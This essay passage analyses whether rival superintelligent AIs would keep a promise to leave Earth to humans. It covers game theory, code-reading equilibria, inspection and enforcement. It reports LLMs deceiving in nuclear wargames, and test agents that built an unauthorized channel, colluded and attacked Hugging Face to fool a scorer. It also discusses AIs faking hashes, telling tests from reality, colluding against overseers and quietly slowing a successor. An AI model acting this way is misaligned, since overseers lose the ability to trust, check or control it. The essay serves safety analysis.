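B can improve matters by holding all ten copies responsible. The other nine would then lose 1.62 between them for something they hadn't done, which would give them a strong motive to restrain the tenth. The rule is harsh, and it works only if B can tell whose descendant it is dealing with. A copy might also extort the others by threatening to seize Earth.

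When an AI replaces itself with something more capable, the danger is instead that the new system might not share its goals. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 within about a month. Gatlen thinks a real Agent-4 would hesitate, because it would have the same problem with Agent-5 that humans have with Agent-4. He gives it only a 7 per cent chance of solving that problem well enough in a month, and a 21 per cent chance of believing that it had. If it had doubts, it might quietly slow down work on its successor.

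An AI this careful would try to pass on its goals to its successor, but that may not preserve the promise. If A keeps its promise only because it would lose too much by breaking it, a successor with exactly the same goals will reconsider the promise based on its own situation. By then, the successor may be much stronger than B and have far less to lose.

### Whether today's models do what they announce

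There is a little experimental evidence on whether current AI models act as they say they will. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers through a crisis. All three models now have successors. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

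On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and an action, which could differ from the signal. The options were on a 30-step scale from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each step a score between −95 and 1,000, which the models couldn't see, and counted an action as matching its signal if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

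| Model | Matched its signal | Went further | Stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

How often Claude did what it had signalled depended on the stakes. When its action scored below 200, it matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500, it matched them only 27 per cent of the time and went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Above 500, it went further 60 per cent of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it when more was.

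Some of the pattern may come from the scoring. Payne sorts the turns by what Claude did, so a turn on which it announced something mild and did something extreme is automatically counted in the upper range. The steps are also much farther apart near the top. Lower down, a model could go a step too far and still be within 50 points of its signal, but in most of the nuclear range one extra step would count as a mismatch. Claude's private reasoning does include deliberate deception, so Payne's interpretation may well be right, but the percentages probably exaggerate the contrast.

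GPT-5.2 behaved more aggressively when a game had a deadline. It was restrained in its four games without one and lost them all to the other models. In the eight games with a deadline, it won six and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and launched a nuclear strike. This looks like the last-period problem. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one in which the side that hesitated would face annihilation, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

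These games are a poor test of promises. Each model saw its opponent's signal only on the next turn, after both had acted, so a signal was closer to a forecast the opponent could check later than to a promise it could rely on. One side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so the models had almost no cooperation to protect, and s in the formula was close to zero. Payne also told them that one leader was cunning and unpredictable, and that backing down would invite further challenges. With so few games, he does not claim statistical confidence for all of his results.

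AI players behaved differently in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), which had them manage a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. These players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference mattered. If it was the objective, how a developer words an AI's goal could affect its restraint more than anything it has said to its rival.

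The models may not have settled intentions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models thousands of prompts about nuclear policy, repeating each prompt five times with the answer options shuffled. In crises, the share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 to 23 per cent across models. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. A model that varies this much might promise restraint on one run and refuse on the next, even in the same circumstances.

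None of these three experiments let the players agree to drop a promise that protected someone else. Researchers could test that with current models. They would need a game in which two players profit from working together and a third player, who has no moves, owns something the other two want.

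## How compliance could be checked

B can punish a seizure only if it notices it, so it has to watch A's *conduct*, meaning the land A uses, the energy it consumes, what it launches and what it owns. To rely on A's rewritten goals, B also has to examine A's *intention*, which includes any plan to break the promise and anything A would do if circumstances changed. A might have no plan to take Earth today but still be the kind of system that would take it if B's industry collapsed, and its conduct would give no sign of this until then.

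### Watching what A does

A sudden seizure would be hard to miss. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories in about three months, and anyone with a satellite could see this. Burying the factories would do little to hide them, because they would still give off heat. In the earlier example with δ at 0.9, A keeps its promise if B would respond within six years, and B would see a seizure like this within days.

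Slow encroachment might escape notice for longer than six years. The Sun's output varies by about 0.1 per cent over its eleven-year cycle. If A moved small collectors in front of the Sun and dimmed it by another 0.01 per cent each year, the dimming would take ten years to match that variation. A telescope would detect one large collector crossing the Sun's face, but not millions of small ones. B would do better to watch the factories that make the collectors than to measure the light.

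A could also acquire Earth gradually by buying separate plots of land. A land registry lists a buyer's name, but the buyer might be a shell company, or a person whom A pays to hold the title. B could see every sale and not realise that all the land was going to the same owner.

Persuasion is harder to police because A may have nothing to hide. Suppose a government leases A a coastline after a public debate and a vote. B can read the lease and count the factories, but it can't tell whether the voters came to want this on their own or because A had spent years persuading them. If the agreement lets AIs use land with human consent, B has to judge whether the consent was real. If it forbids AIs to use the land even with consent, the factories are a breach however A got the lease.

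### Programs that read each other

B can't tell from A's conduct what A would do in a situation that hasn't come up. If A were a short computer program, B could find out by reading it.

Suppose A and B each choose once, at the same moment, whether to spare Earth or take as much of it as they can. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's, using the figures in Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

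| | B spares Earth | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A spares Earth | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A grabs | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more by grabbing, and the same is true for B. So both grab and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had grabbed. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Since they choose only once, neither has any future cooperation to lose.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game by having each player submit a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs. The simplest program that produces cooperation is:

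*If the other program is identical to this one, spare Earth. Otherwise, grab.*

If A and B both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, even a program that differs only in what it does at the last moment, the texts don't match, so B's program grabs and A gets at most 1. A therefore has no reason to switch. The promise holds even if they play only once, when the threat of losing future cooperation would not work.

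Tennenholtz also proves that in any game of this kind, suitable programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what the others could not stop it from getting. Reading each other's code therefore helps the AIs keep whichever deal they prefer, including one that is bad for humans. For example, if A and B could get 3.5 each by dividing Earth in an orderly way, they could replace "spare Earth" with "take the agreed half", and the same method would hold them to that deal.

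The copy-matching program is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a trivial change to one program's code, such as an added comment, which would make two otherwise equivalent programs refuse to cooperate. A and B have different goals, so their full code would never match anyway. They would have to write one treaty program together and let it make all their decisions about Earth.

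*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that responds to another program's behaviour instead of its text. FairBot spares Earth if it can prove that the other program will, and otherwise grabs it. When two FairBots meet, the outcome isn't obvious, because each one's choice depends on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both spare Earth. Under the theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

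If there were a proof that both FairBots spare Earth, each would find it and spare Earth, so the proven statement would be true. Anyone can check this by reading the two programs, so the proof system can check it too. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both FairBots spare Earth. Each FairBot finds the proof and spares Earth. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. Neither can be cheated, provided the proof system never proves anything false.

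*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers a fix that needs no proofs. Its program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but every level has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating, and the levels above copy that cooperation. With ε at 0.1, the chain lasts about ten levels on average. An opponent that always grabs gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. That is no better than the 3 it could get by cooperating, as long as ε is at most two-thirds.

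Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that these later programs, his own and three kinds based on proofs, also cooperate with each other in any pairing, with a small adjustment to one of them. The copy-matching program cooperates with none of them. With the later programs, A and B would not need to agree on how to write their programs, which removes much of the fragility.

PrudentBot, one of the programs in that note, should worry humans. Barasz and colleagues think FairBot is too generous because it cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally. Their PrudentBot exploits such programs. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. Humans who have lost the power to retaliate are much like the unconditional cooperator, because nothing they do depends on how A treats them. A and B could therefore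 both be PrudentBots and trust each other completely while robbing everyone else.

### What language models do with one another's code

These results were mostly theoretical for many years. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programmers submitted arbitrary programs that could read each other's code. Analysing an opponent was so difficult that the top three finishers ignored the other program's code and played at random.

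Language models read code much better than the 2013 entries did. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner 2025), models read 239 human-written strategies for repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To keep the models from relying on helpful names, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names, and in a harder version they scrambled every name in the code. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88 per cent correct on the disguised code and 84.2 per cent on the scrambled code.

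That is impressive for a model that has since been surpassed, but it still erred on about one program in eight. The strategies were also short, and whoever wrote them had little reason to mislead a reader. B would be reading a vast system built by a rival that might gain a planet by fooling it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of a Chinese model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a new program after seeing its opponent's previous one, and the programs could read each other's code while they played. Some copies were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The copies told to deceive wrote the most programs designed to mislead, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

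Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which the more successful types became more common, and the long-run results depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt an opponent by taking its coins, the plain score-maximisers always won. The programs read each other's code most at the beginning and later relied more on how the opponent had played. A and B couldn't learn that way about a seizure, because it would happen only once.

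Glass replaced the code with ordinary English. His tournament pitted nine strategies against each other in a game in which one player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split some money or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and applied the decider's strategy. The winning strategy shared with any strategy that would share with it, and the one that always took everything came last. Two other models judged the same games and disagreed with at most three of the 81 decisions.

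The strategies that finished second and third treat unconditional sharers differently, which matters for Earth. The runner-up takes from players who share with everybody, because their generosity sustains cheats. The third strategy protects those players by treating each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares. Glass simulated populations under strong selection from 2,000 random starting points. In about 80 per cent of cases the unconditional sharers nearly disappeared, and in the rest the protective strategy kept them from dying out.

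The 80 per cent figure comes from nine strategies and one simple game, so it is not a forecast. But the result suggests that, to protect humans, B would have to read how A treats parties that can't fight back, as well as whether A will cooperate with B. B would also have to make its own cooperation depend on how A treats those parties.

### Why reading an AI is harder than reading a program

FairBot is only a few lines long, and one of them contains its decision. A large neural network consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers set by training, with no readable line instructing it to spare Earth. Researchers can sometimes connect a pattern in the numbers with a particular kind of input or output. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can tell with certainty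 how such a system would act in situations unlike its training.

Copy-matching would still work on networks, because a computer can compare two files without understanding either. A and B could install identical networks to make their decisions about Earth, and each could confirm that the other's network matched its own. They still wouldn't know what the network would do if someone offered it Earth.

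B could test A instead of reading it. But *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests deter cheating only if the player can't distinguish a test from the real thing. To test whether A would seize Earth if B were helpless, B would have to fake its own collapse convincingly, because A could behave well in every test it recognised.

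Even if B understood A's network perfectly, it would still need to know that the network it had inspected was the one making the decisions. B could inspect a copy of A, record its hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file), and require A's chips to report the hash of whatever they load. But if A made the chips, it could design them to report the expected hash while running something else. A and B could build the chips together, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do for Consensus-1, but B would still have to be sure that A had no other chips hidden elsewhere, perhaps on an asteroid. And if A kept learning after the inspection, it would no longer be exactly the system that B inspected.

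Whether inspection helps depends on these details. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are those of the ordinary game, where nobody reads programs. With the payoffs above, the only such outcome is that both AIs grab.

Partial inspection can still help, so B might not need to understand A completely. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight programs with imperfect information about their opponents. More information generally allowed the programs to sustain more cooperation, except over some narrow ranges when they had very little.

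Duclaux and colleagues see this as a problem because they are studying collusion. Developers often plan to have one AI supervise another, and that fails if the two cooperate against the people relying on them. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that developers may want to control how much AIs can learn about each other. Humans hoping for a renunciation to protect them would face a hard choice, because the openness that lets A and B trust each other's promises also lets them plan a joint seizure safely.

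### What humans could check

Scher and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted the nearest thing to a detailed inspection scheme. Their proposed agreement between governments, led by the United States and China, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It would ban any AI training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

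Governments can check these limits because advanced training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Under the draft, they would first locate existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence work and measurements of electricity use. They could demand to inspect suspicious sites at short notice. They would track new chips from the factory and monitor what the chips were doing, starting with whether they were training a new AI or running an existing one. The draft also bans some research, which is harder to detect than a data centre, so inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers.

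Humans could use much of this to check whether A and B were leaving Earth on schedule. If the agreement listed every data centre with a closing date, inspectors could visit each one and read the electricity meter. This would work only while the AIs depended on hardware that humans could find. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring may become impossible if chips spread widely or become easier to make. An AI that builds its own chips on the Moon would have no suppliers for inspectors to question, and probably no employees who might report violations.

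The draft also deals almost entirely with conduct. An inspector can check whether a data centre is running an approved model, but not whether that model would take Earth in thirty years.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would follow instructions from the state that deployed them, except where doing so would break a particular treaty. If this worked, the treaty would be partly self-enforcing, and governments might not have to reveal as many secrets to one another's inspectors. The article presents this as a commitment that other states could verify if the technical and legal problems can be solved.

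But it replaces the question of whether an AI is obeying the treaty with the question of whether its developer made it obedient, which is at least as hard to answer. Developers can train a model on a legal text without making it follow the law. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions Defense Llama, a military model whose developer advertises that the training data included the norms of humanitarian law. That is weak evidence of how the model would act in combat.

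The proposal also covers only AIs that act for states, but A and B act for themselves. If A and B adopted it anyway, humans would still need to know which treaty they followed and whether they could release each other from that treaty.

For now, the most direct evidence humans have about an AI's intentions is the reasoning many models write out before they act. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs of a plan, though it may leave out things that influenced the decision. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

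### What AIs might verify and humans could not

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that superintelligent AIs could establish trust with each other in ways that humans can't. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that other AIs could read them, or build a joint successor. If an AI offered humans a similar arrangement, the humans couldn't propose a trustworthy design of their own or tell an honest design from a trap.

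Humans are also at a disadvantage when they make promises themselves. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that programs can be transparent to one another "in a way humans cannot". B can let A read its source code to check that B would keep its side of a conditional bargain. A human parliament can't offer A that assurance, which makes B a more attractive partner.

The AIs' advantage over humans is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it. B may be far better than any human at reading another AI's mind, but A would be correspondingly better at hiding things in its own. The strongest reason to expect the AIs to succeed is that A might want B to read its mind, since A can't get a deal otherwise. A could then rebuild itself in a simpler form that B could read more easily, at the risk of becoming less capable or easier to attack.

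A could try to make itself readable to humans as well. For example, it might have every decision about Earth made by a short program that a competent engineer could understand in an afternoon. The engineer would still have to establish that all of A's factories and ships obeyed that program and that A had no others. That would mean checking all of A, including whatever it has built in space, which humans probably could not do without help from another AI.

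B would be the obvious system to ask whether A was keeping its promise, since B would have good reason to expose A if A were planning to take Earth alone. But if the two had agreed to divide the planet between them, each would report that the other was keeping its promise.

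## Who would enforce the renunciation

If an inspector finds A building factories in Siberia after the date when it should have left, someone still has to make A stop. That could be B and any other rivals, an arbiter AI they built for the purpose, human governments with AIs loyal to them, or a legal system that covers both humans and AIs. Any of these would need the power to hurt A and a reason to use it.

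### Rival AIs

B could stop trading with A, bomb the new factories or seize some of A's collectors in space. B would have to give something up for each response, and it isn't obvious what B would gain.

Suppose the two have finished their Dyson swarm, and count the Sun's whole output over a year as one year's income. Earth's sunlight is one part in 2.2 billion of that. A conflict that cost 0.001 per cent of one year's income would be a very small war, but in years of Earth's sunlight it would cost

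0.00001 × 2.2 billion = 22,000 years

At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, having Earth's sunlight forever is worth only about 20 years of it. A would be foolish to fight B for so little. But B would be even more foolish to defend Earth, because it wasn't using the sunlight and has less to gain from a fight than A does. If A works this out, it can expect to take Earth without a fight and lose almost nothing by doing so.

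A perfectly patient AI, one that didn't discount the future at all, would value Earth more. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, and over that time the sunlight reaching Earth adds up to more than two years of the Sun's entire output. Such an AI would accept a small war for that, if it risked nothing worse. But patience wouldn't make that sunlight any more useful to B, which had promised to leave it alone.

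B's threat to fight if A takes Earth is most believable in the early years, when most industry is still on the planet and B has a great deal to lose. But a war in those years would be fought on Earth, so humans would be less likely to survive it than a later one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that a breakdown in bargaining between AI systems could, at worst, end in human extinction.

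### When a border matters more than the land

States do sometimes fight over places that aren't worth a war. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling argues that a country has to persuade others it will defend places abroad, while nobody doubts it will defend its homeland. He thinks it may fight for a distant place mainly because other countries will use its response to predict what it would do elsewhere.

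Earth would lie outside B's territory, but B might still learn something about A's intentions if A seized it. Suppose B values its holdings in space at 20 years of its income, and a firm response would cost it 0.001 per cent of one year's income. If the seizure reveals even a one-in-two-million chance that A will go on to take everything B has, and the response would remove that chance, then B should respond, regardless of what Earth's sunlight is worth.

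A border can only work this way if both sides can see when someone has crossed it. *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a passage in which Schelling gives an example from the Korean War, the Yalu River, which was distinctive both as a river and as the boundary between North Korea and Manchuria. Schelling also thought a rule against any nuclear weapons was simpler to keep than a rule allowing a few, because an army that has used one on a bridge will find a second target almost as compelling.

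"No AI industry on Earth" is an all-or-none rule, unlike "no more than 2 per cent of the land", where A could always argue that 3 per cent is not much worse. But A and B would start out on Earth, so the rule would only become clear when the last data centre there closed. Even then, the protection of sunlight would remain a matter of degree, since A could dim it by a hundredth of a per cent at a time.

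B also learns much less from the crossing if A asks first. If A explains that it wants only Earth and compensates B for its consent, B has little reason to fear for its own holdings, and the two can agree to drop the promise. Or B might draw its line somewhere else, such as around its own half of the swarm, where it already has something to defend.

B could try to make its threat more believable by stationing something on Earth. In the Cold War, the United States kept a garrison in West Berlin that was far too small to stop a Soviet attack. Schelling thought the garrison was useful because its soldiers could die, which would force their country to fight. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) recounts this reasoning but disputes it, arguing that small deployments don't deter aggression.

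The method looks weaker still for AIs. Soldiers' deaths anger the public, which puts pressure on a government, whereas B could restore its garrison from a backup. B could instead write automatic retaliation into a program that A can read. That would make the threat credible, but B would have to want to bind itself to spending a lot of resources on a fight over a planet it doesn't use.

### Why the rivals might side with each other

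Even a reluctant B is at least A's rival, but Yudkowsky thinks humans shouldn't take much comfort from that. He argues that if twenty entities much smarter than humans could all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, they would find a way to cooperate, however cleverly humans had tried to prevent it.

Rival AIs wouldn't need to like each other or share goals to make a deal. Two AIs with unrelated goals might both prefer killing all humans and tossing a coin for the universe to giving humans time to switch them both off. On Yudkowsky's account, humans couldn't join the deal because each member has to predict how the others think, and only AIs could predict how the other AIs think.

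*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with ordinary diplomacy. In its example, two hostile industrial nations want to colonise the land of a pre-industrial tribe. A member of the tribe offers to show one nation where the resources are and help it trap the other, in exchange for protecting the tribe. The offer is sensible, and the nation takes it seriously.

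But the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets him. They understand each other's hints and have bigger matters to settle, such as a trade treaty. His would-be ally uses his offer as leverage in another dispute, so the other nation learns of it and makes a better one. By the time he comes back, the nations have agreed to cheat him. The post attributes this to bandwidth. The powerful parties can negotiate many rounds in the time the weak party takes to negotiate one, and each round is another chance to adjust the deal at his expense.

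A commenter objected that colonial powers constantly fought each other and that native peoples took sides. In North America, the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, and the commenter thought their choice of allies had probably mattered. The post's author asked in reply how often the colonised had ended up better off.

Slow negotiation explains why a weak party such as the tribe gets poor terms, but it doesn't show that the strong parties will always find a division they both prefer to leaving the place alone. Britain and France talked to each other far more than either talked to Siam, yet central Siam stayed independent because each preferred that to seeing the other there.

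The engineer Eric Drexler has long argued that collusion among AIs isn't inevitable. He says collusion is easy when the systems are few and similar, can talk freely, and can watch each other's actions over many rounds. It is much harder with many systems that have different histories and opposing jobs, especially if each makes a single decision without remembering earlier ones and can send messages only through a few narrow channels. It is harder still if a single defector can ruin the scheme.

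Developers could create those conditions on purpose. For example, they might have several AIs propose answers to a question and different AIs check them for mistakes and tricks. Drexler claims only that some arrangement of this kind would be safe, so a critic can't refute him by describing one that would fail.

Yudkowsky grants that a group of twenty superintelligences could include a traitor, and that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating. But he asks what anyone would do with the weaker systems in the six months before someone else built stronger ones. Drexler proposes using them to design defences, and building those defences before the stronger systems exist.

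I think Drexler has the stronger argument about systems that humans still run, because humans decide what those systems remember and whom they can talk to. His argument doesn't apply to A and B, because there are only two of them, they talk freely, and they watch each other for centuries. Those are the conditions under which he expects collusion to be easy. A and B can't give them up, because B also needs repeated dealings and a clear view of A's conduct to punish a breach.

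### Allies who care about humans

The commenter who brought up the Cherokee also made a stronger objection to the *A common sense argument* post. AIs that care about nothing human probably don't care about each other's goals either. But some AIs may share some human goals, which would give them something in common. Concern for humans could be their focal point, a choice each makes because it expects the others to make it. The indifferent AIs might then form an alliance too, but only out of necessity. The commenter compares the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

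That comparison is less encouraging than it sounds. The Soviet Union joined the Allies because Germany invaded it, less than two years after it had helped Germany divide Poland. Britain had gone to war over Poland, but when the Allies won, Poland ended up under Soviet control. A coalition that includes humans' friends might likewise win its war and then reward a necessary partner with something that belongs to humans.

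*Emergent Alignment via Competition*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives some mathematical support for the idea that imperfect allies can be enough. It models a person who consults several AI advisers, each misaligned in a different way. If what the person wants is close to some weighted average of what the advisers want, competition between them can serve the person about as well as one perfectly aligned adviser. One adviser might care too much about safety and another too much about wealth, while the person wants a mixture. A suitable average is easier to find when the advisers are more varied.

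However, if every AI puts zero weight on human survival, any average of their goals will too. The person in the model also makes the final decision, which the advisers can only try to influence, whereas A and B wouldn't need to persuade anyone.

### Agents that joined an attack

The largest documented case of AI agents coordinating against their instructions happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure. The agents set up an unauthorised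 message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they wanted to fool the automated scorer into passing them anyway. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

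How the agents organised themselves is more relevant here than the attack. One agent took charge of several lines of work and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents developed signals for pausing or vetoing each other's actions. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would be useful to the rest.

This is evidence against relying on Drexler's narrow channels, because the agents found a channel that OpenAI hadn't planned for, even though it had intended to keep them apart. It is much weaker evidence about A and B. All the agents were OpenAI's, and those with impossible tasks were looking for the same thing, a trick that would work for everyone. None had to trust a rival with a planet or agree on how to divide one. The records were also so long that Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to AI agents, which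 they describe as often unreliable.

A closer test would give agents from competing developers tasks in which one agent's success made another's less likely. If the agents still cooperated against the people running the test, Yudkowsky's claim would look considerably stronger.

### An arbiter built for the job

An arbiter AI built to enforce the agreement would respond to a breach over Earth as readily as to one over Jupiter, without first weighing whether Earth was worth defending. Depending on its powers, it might shut down A's factories, confiscate some of A's collectors, or refuse to run A's orders on chips it controlled, as Consensus-1 could in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

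To see how strong the arbiter would have to be, suppose A and B each have strength 1, the arbiter has strength c, and the stronger side always wins.

| The breach | What the arbiter needs |
|---|---|
| A seizes Earth and B helps the arbiter | c greater than 0 |
| A seizes Earth and B stays out of it | c greater than 1 |
| A and B seize Earth together | c greater than 2 |

B has little reason to fight over Earth, so an arbiter that needs B's help might not get it. A and B would each want the arbiter to be able to defeat the other without help, so that they don't have to keep large forces themselves. They might therefore agree to set c slightly above 1.

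But that arbiter couldn't stop A and B from acting together. It would need more than half of all the strength in the Solar System to do that, and it could then take whatever it liked from both. A and B would only build an arbiter that strong if they were very sure of its goals. They would also have no selfish reason to want it to have the extra strength, because its only use is to stop them from doing something they had both agreed to do.

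A and B will probably want an arbiter for their own borders, because disputes over half the Sun's output are worth a lot of effort to prevent. This is the best hope for humans, since the same arbiter could look after Earth with almost no extra effort. Someone would still have to ask for a clause covering Earth before A and B finished designing the arbiter.

An arbiter can also fail by enforcing a flawed agreement exactly as written. If the agreement doesn't cover infrared radiation, the arbiter will protect A's right to overheat Earth with it, and there may be nobody left who is strong enough to overrule the arbiter. Rivals who enforce a treaty themselves can at least ignore a bad clause. If the arbiter's makers allow for corrections, they have to decide who can order them. If A and B can, they can also change the arbiter so that it lets them take Earth.

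### Governments with AIs of their own

Human governments would want to defend Earth because their citizens live on it. Earth is nearly everything to them, though it is only one part in 2.2 billion to A. If they had loyal AIs about as capable as A, they could watch for a breach, attack the factories, and threaten A's holdings elsewhere.

The threat wouldn't have to be very large. If A discounts at 5 per cent a year, all of Earth's future sunlight is worth about 20 years' supply to it, which is roughly one hundred-millionth of the Sun's output in one year. If humans could reliably destroy slightly more than that, seizing Earth would be unprofitable. A finished swarm would be spread over a vast area and hard to guard completely, so even a much weaker side may be able to do this.

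Enforcing the promise reliably would be difficult because A could strike first at whatever the governments planned to use, and it would keep growing. If A's industry doubles every year while the defenders' industry stays the same size, the ratio between them grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. The defenders could keep up only by expanding into space themselves. A government that wants to hold A to its promise therefore needs its own AIs in space, which rules out the simple bargain in which AIs take space and humans keep Earth.

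Even then, governments might not use their AIs for this purpose. One government could let A build in a desert in exchange for tax revenue or protection from a neighbour. Its citizens might want the money. Other governments would then have to choose between tolerating the breach and fighting both A and the host government.

The loyal AIs could also be dangerous. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* warns that a group of humans could use its AIs' capabilities to seize control, and adds that one would eventually have to ask who was really in charge. A government able to drive A off Earth could also rule everyone who lived here. If its AIs were only pretending to be loyal, humans would have armed another rival in addition to the ones they already feared.

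### A law that AIs share with humans

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson suggests that humans might not need a special protector. He asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. They would want low prices, people they liked and safety from theft, and wouldn't much care how the locals answered a survey about values.

Hanson thinks humans should look at very capable robots in the same way. Early on, humans can be productive partners to the robots. Later they will have few skills to offer and will live on what they own, like pensioners. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans, a robot can't easily rob a human without weakening the law that stops other robots from robbing it. Hanson expects humans' retirement income to buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in such a rich universe.

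In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson compares this with the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of AIs that humans could prove would always have benign values, as would every system those AIs went on to build. He thinks it would be far easier to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He says this has many successful historical precedents.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related argument about the years before humans lose their leverage. In their formal model, today's law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They propose giving AIs contract and property rights as a way out.

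A reader of Hanson's post wondered why anyone who could make robots value the law wouldn't also give them other good values, such as non-violence. But Hanson's argument can work even if robots don't value the law, as long as they expect other robots to punish them for breaking it.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a LessWrong post, explains how enforcement could work. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law is a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed, so that any gang of thieves faces a stronger force. Anyone who wants to break the arrangement has to recruit allies who hold most of the power before the existing majority finds out. People who hear of the plan have reason to report it, because the group may punish them if they don't.

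This protects humans well only if there are many AIs. Suppose each AI that hears of a plot to rob humans has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A plot that has to recruit two AIs has a 98 per cent chance of staying secret. That chance falls to 61 per cent if the plot has to recruit 50, and to less than 1 per cent if it has to recruit 500. If A and B are the only AIs, there is no majority to hide from. The plot also needs no secrecy if the AIs don't regard robbing humans as a crime.

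### Stealing eggs from a hen

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs wouldn't regard taking human property as theft. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his hens concludes that he is a thief. AIs could likewise take what humans own and stay scrupulously honest with each other. The book also describes a city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the major decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. One can predict that the humans in that city would take over without knowing exactly how.

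Hanson's own post gives the awkward example of wild animals, which he says people don't really like and which aren't law-abiding or productive partners. Humans can understand a contract, unlike mice, but the difference might not seem important to a fast enough AI.

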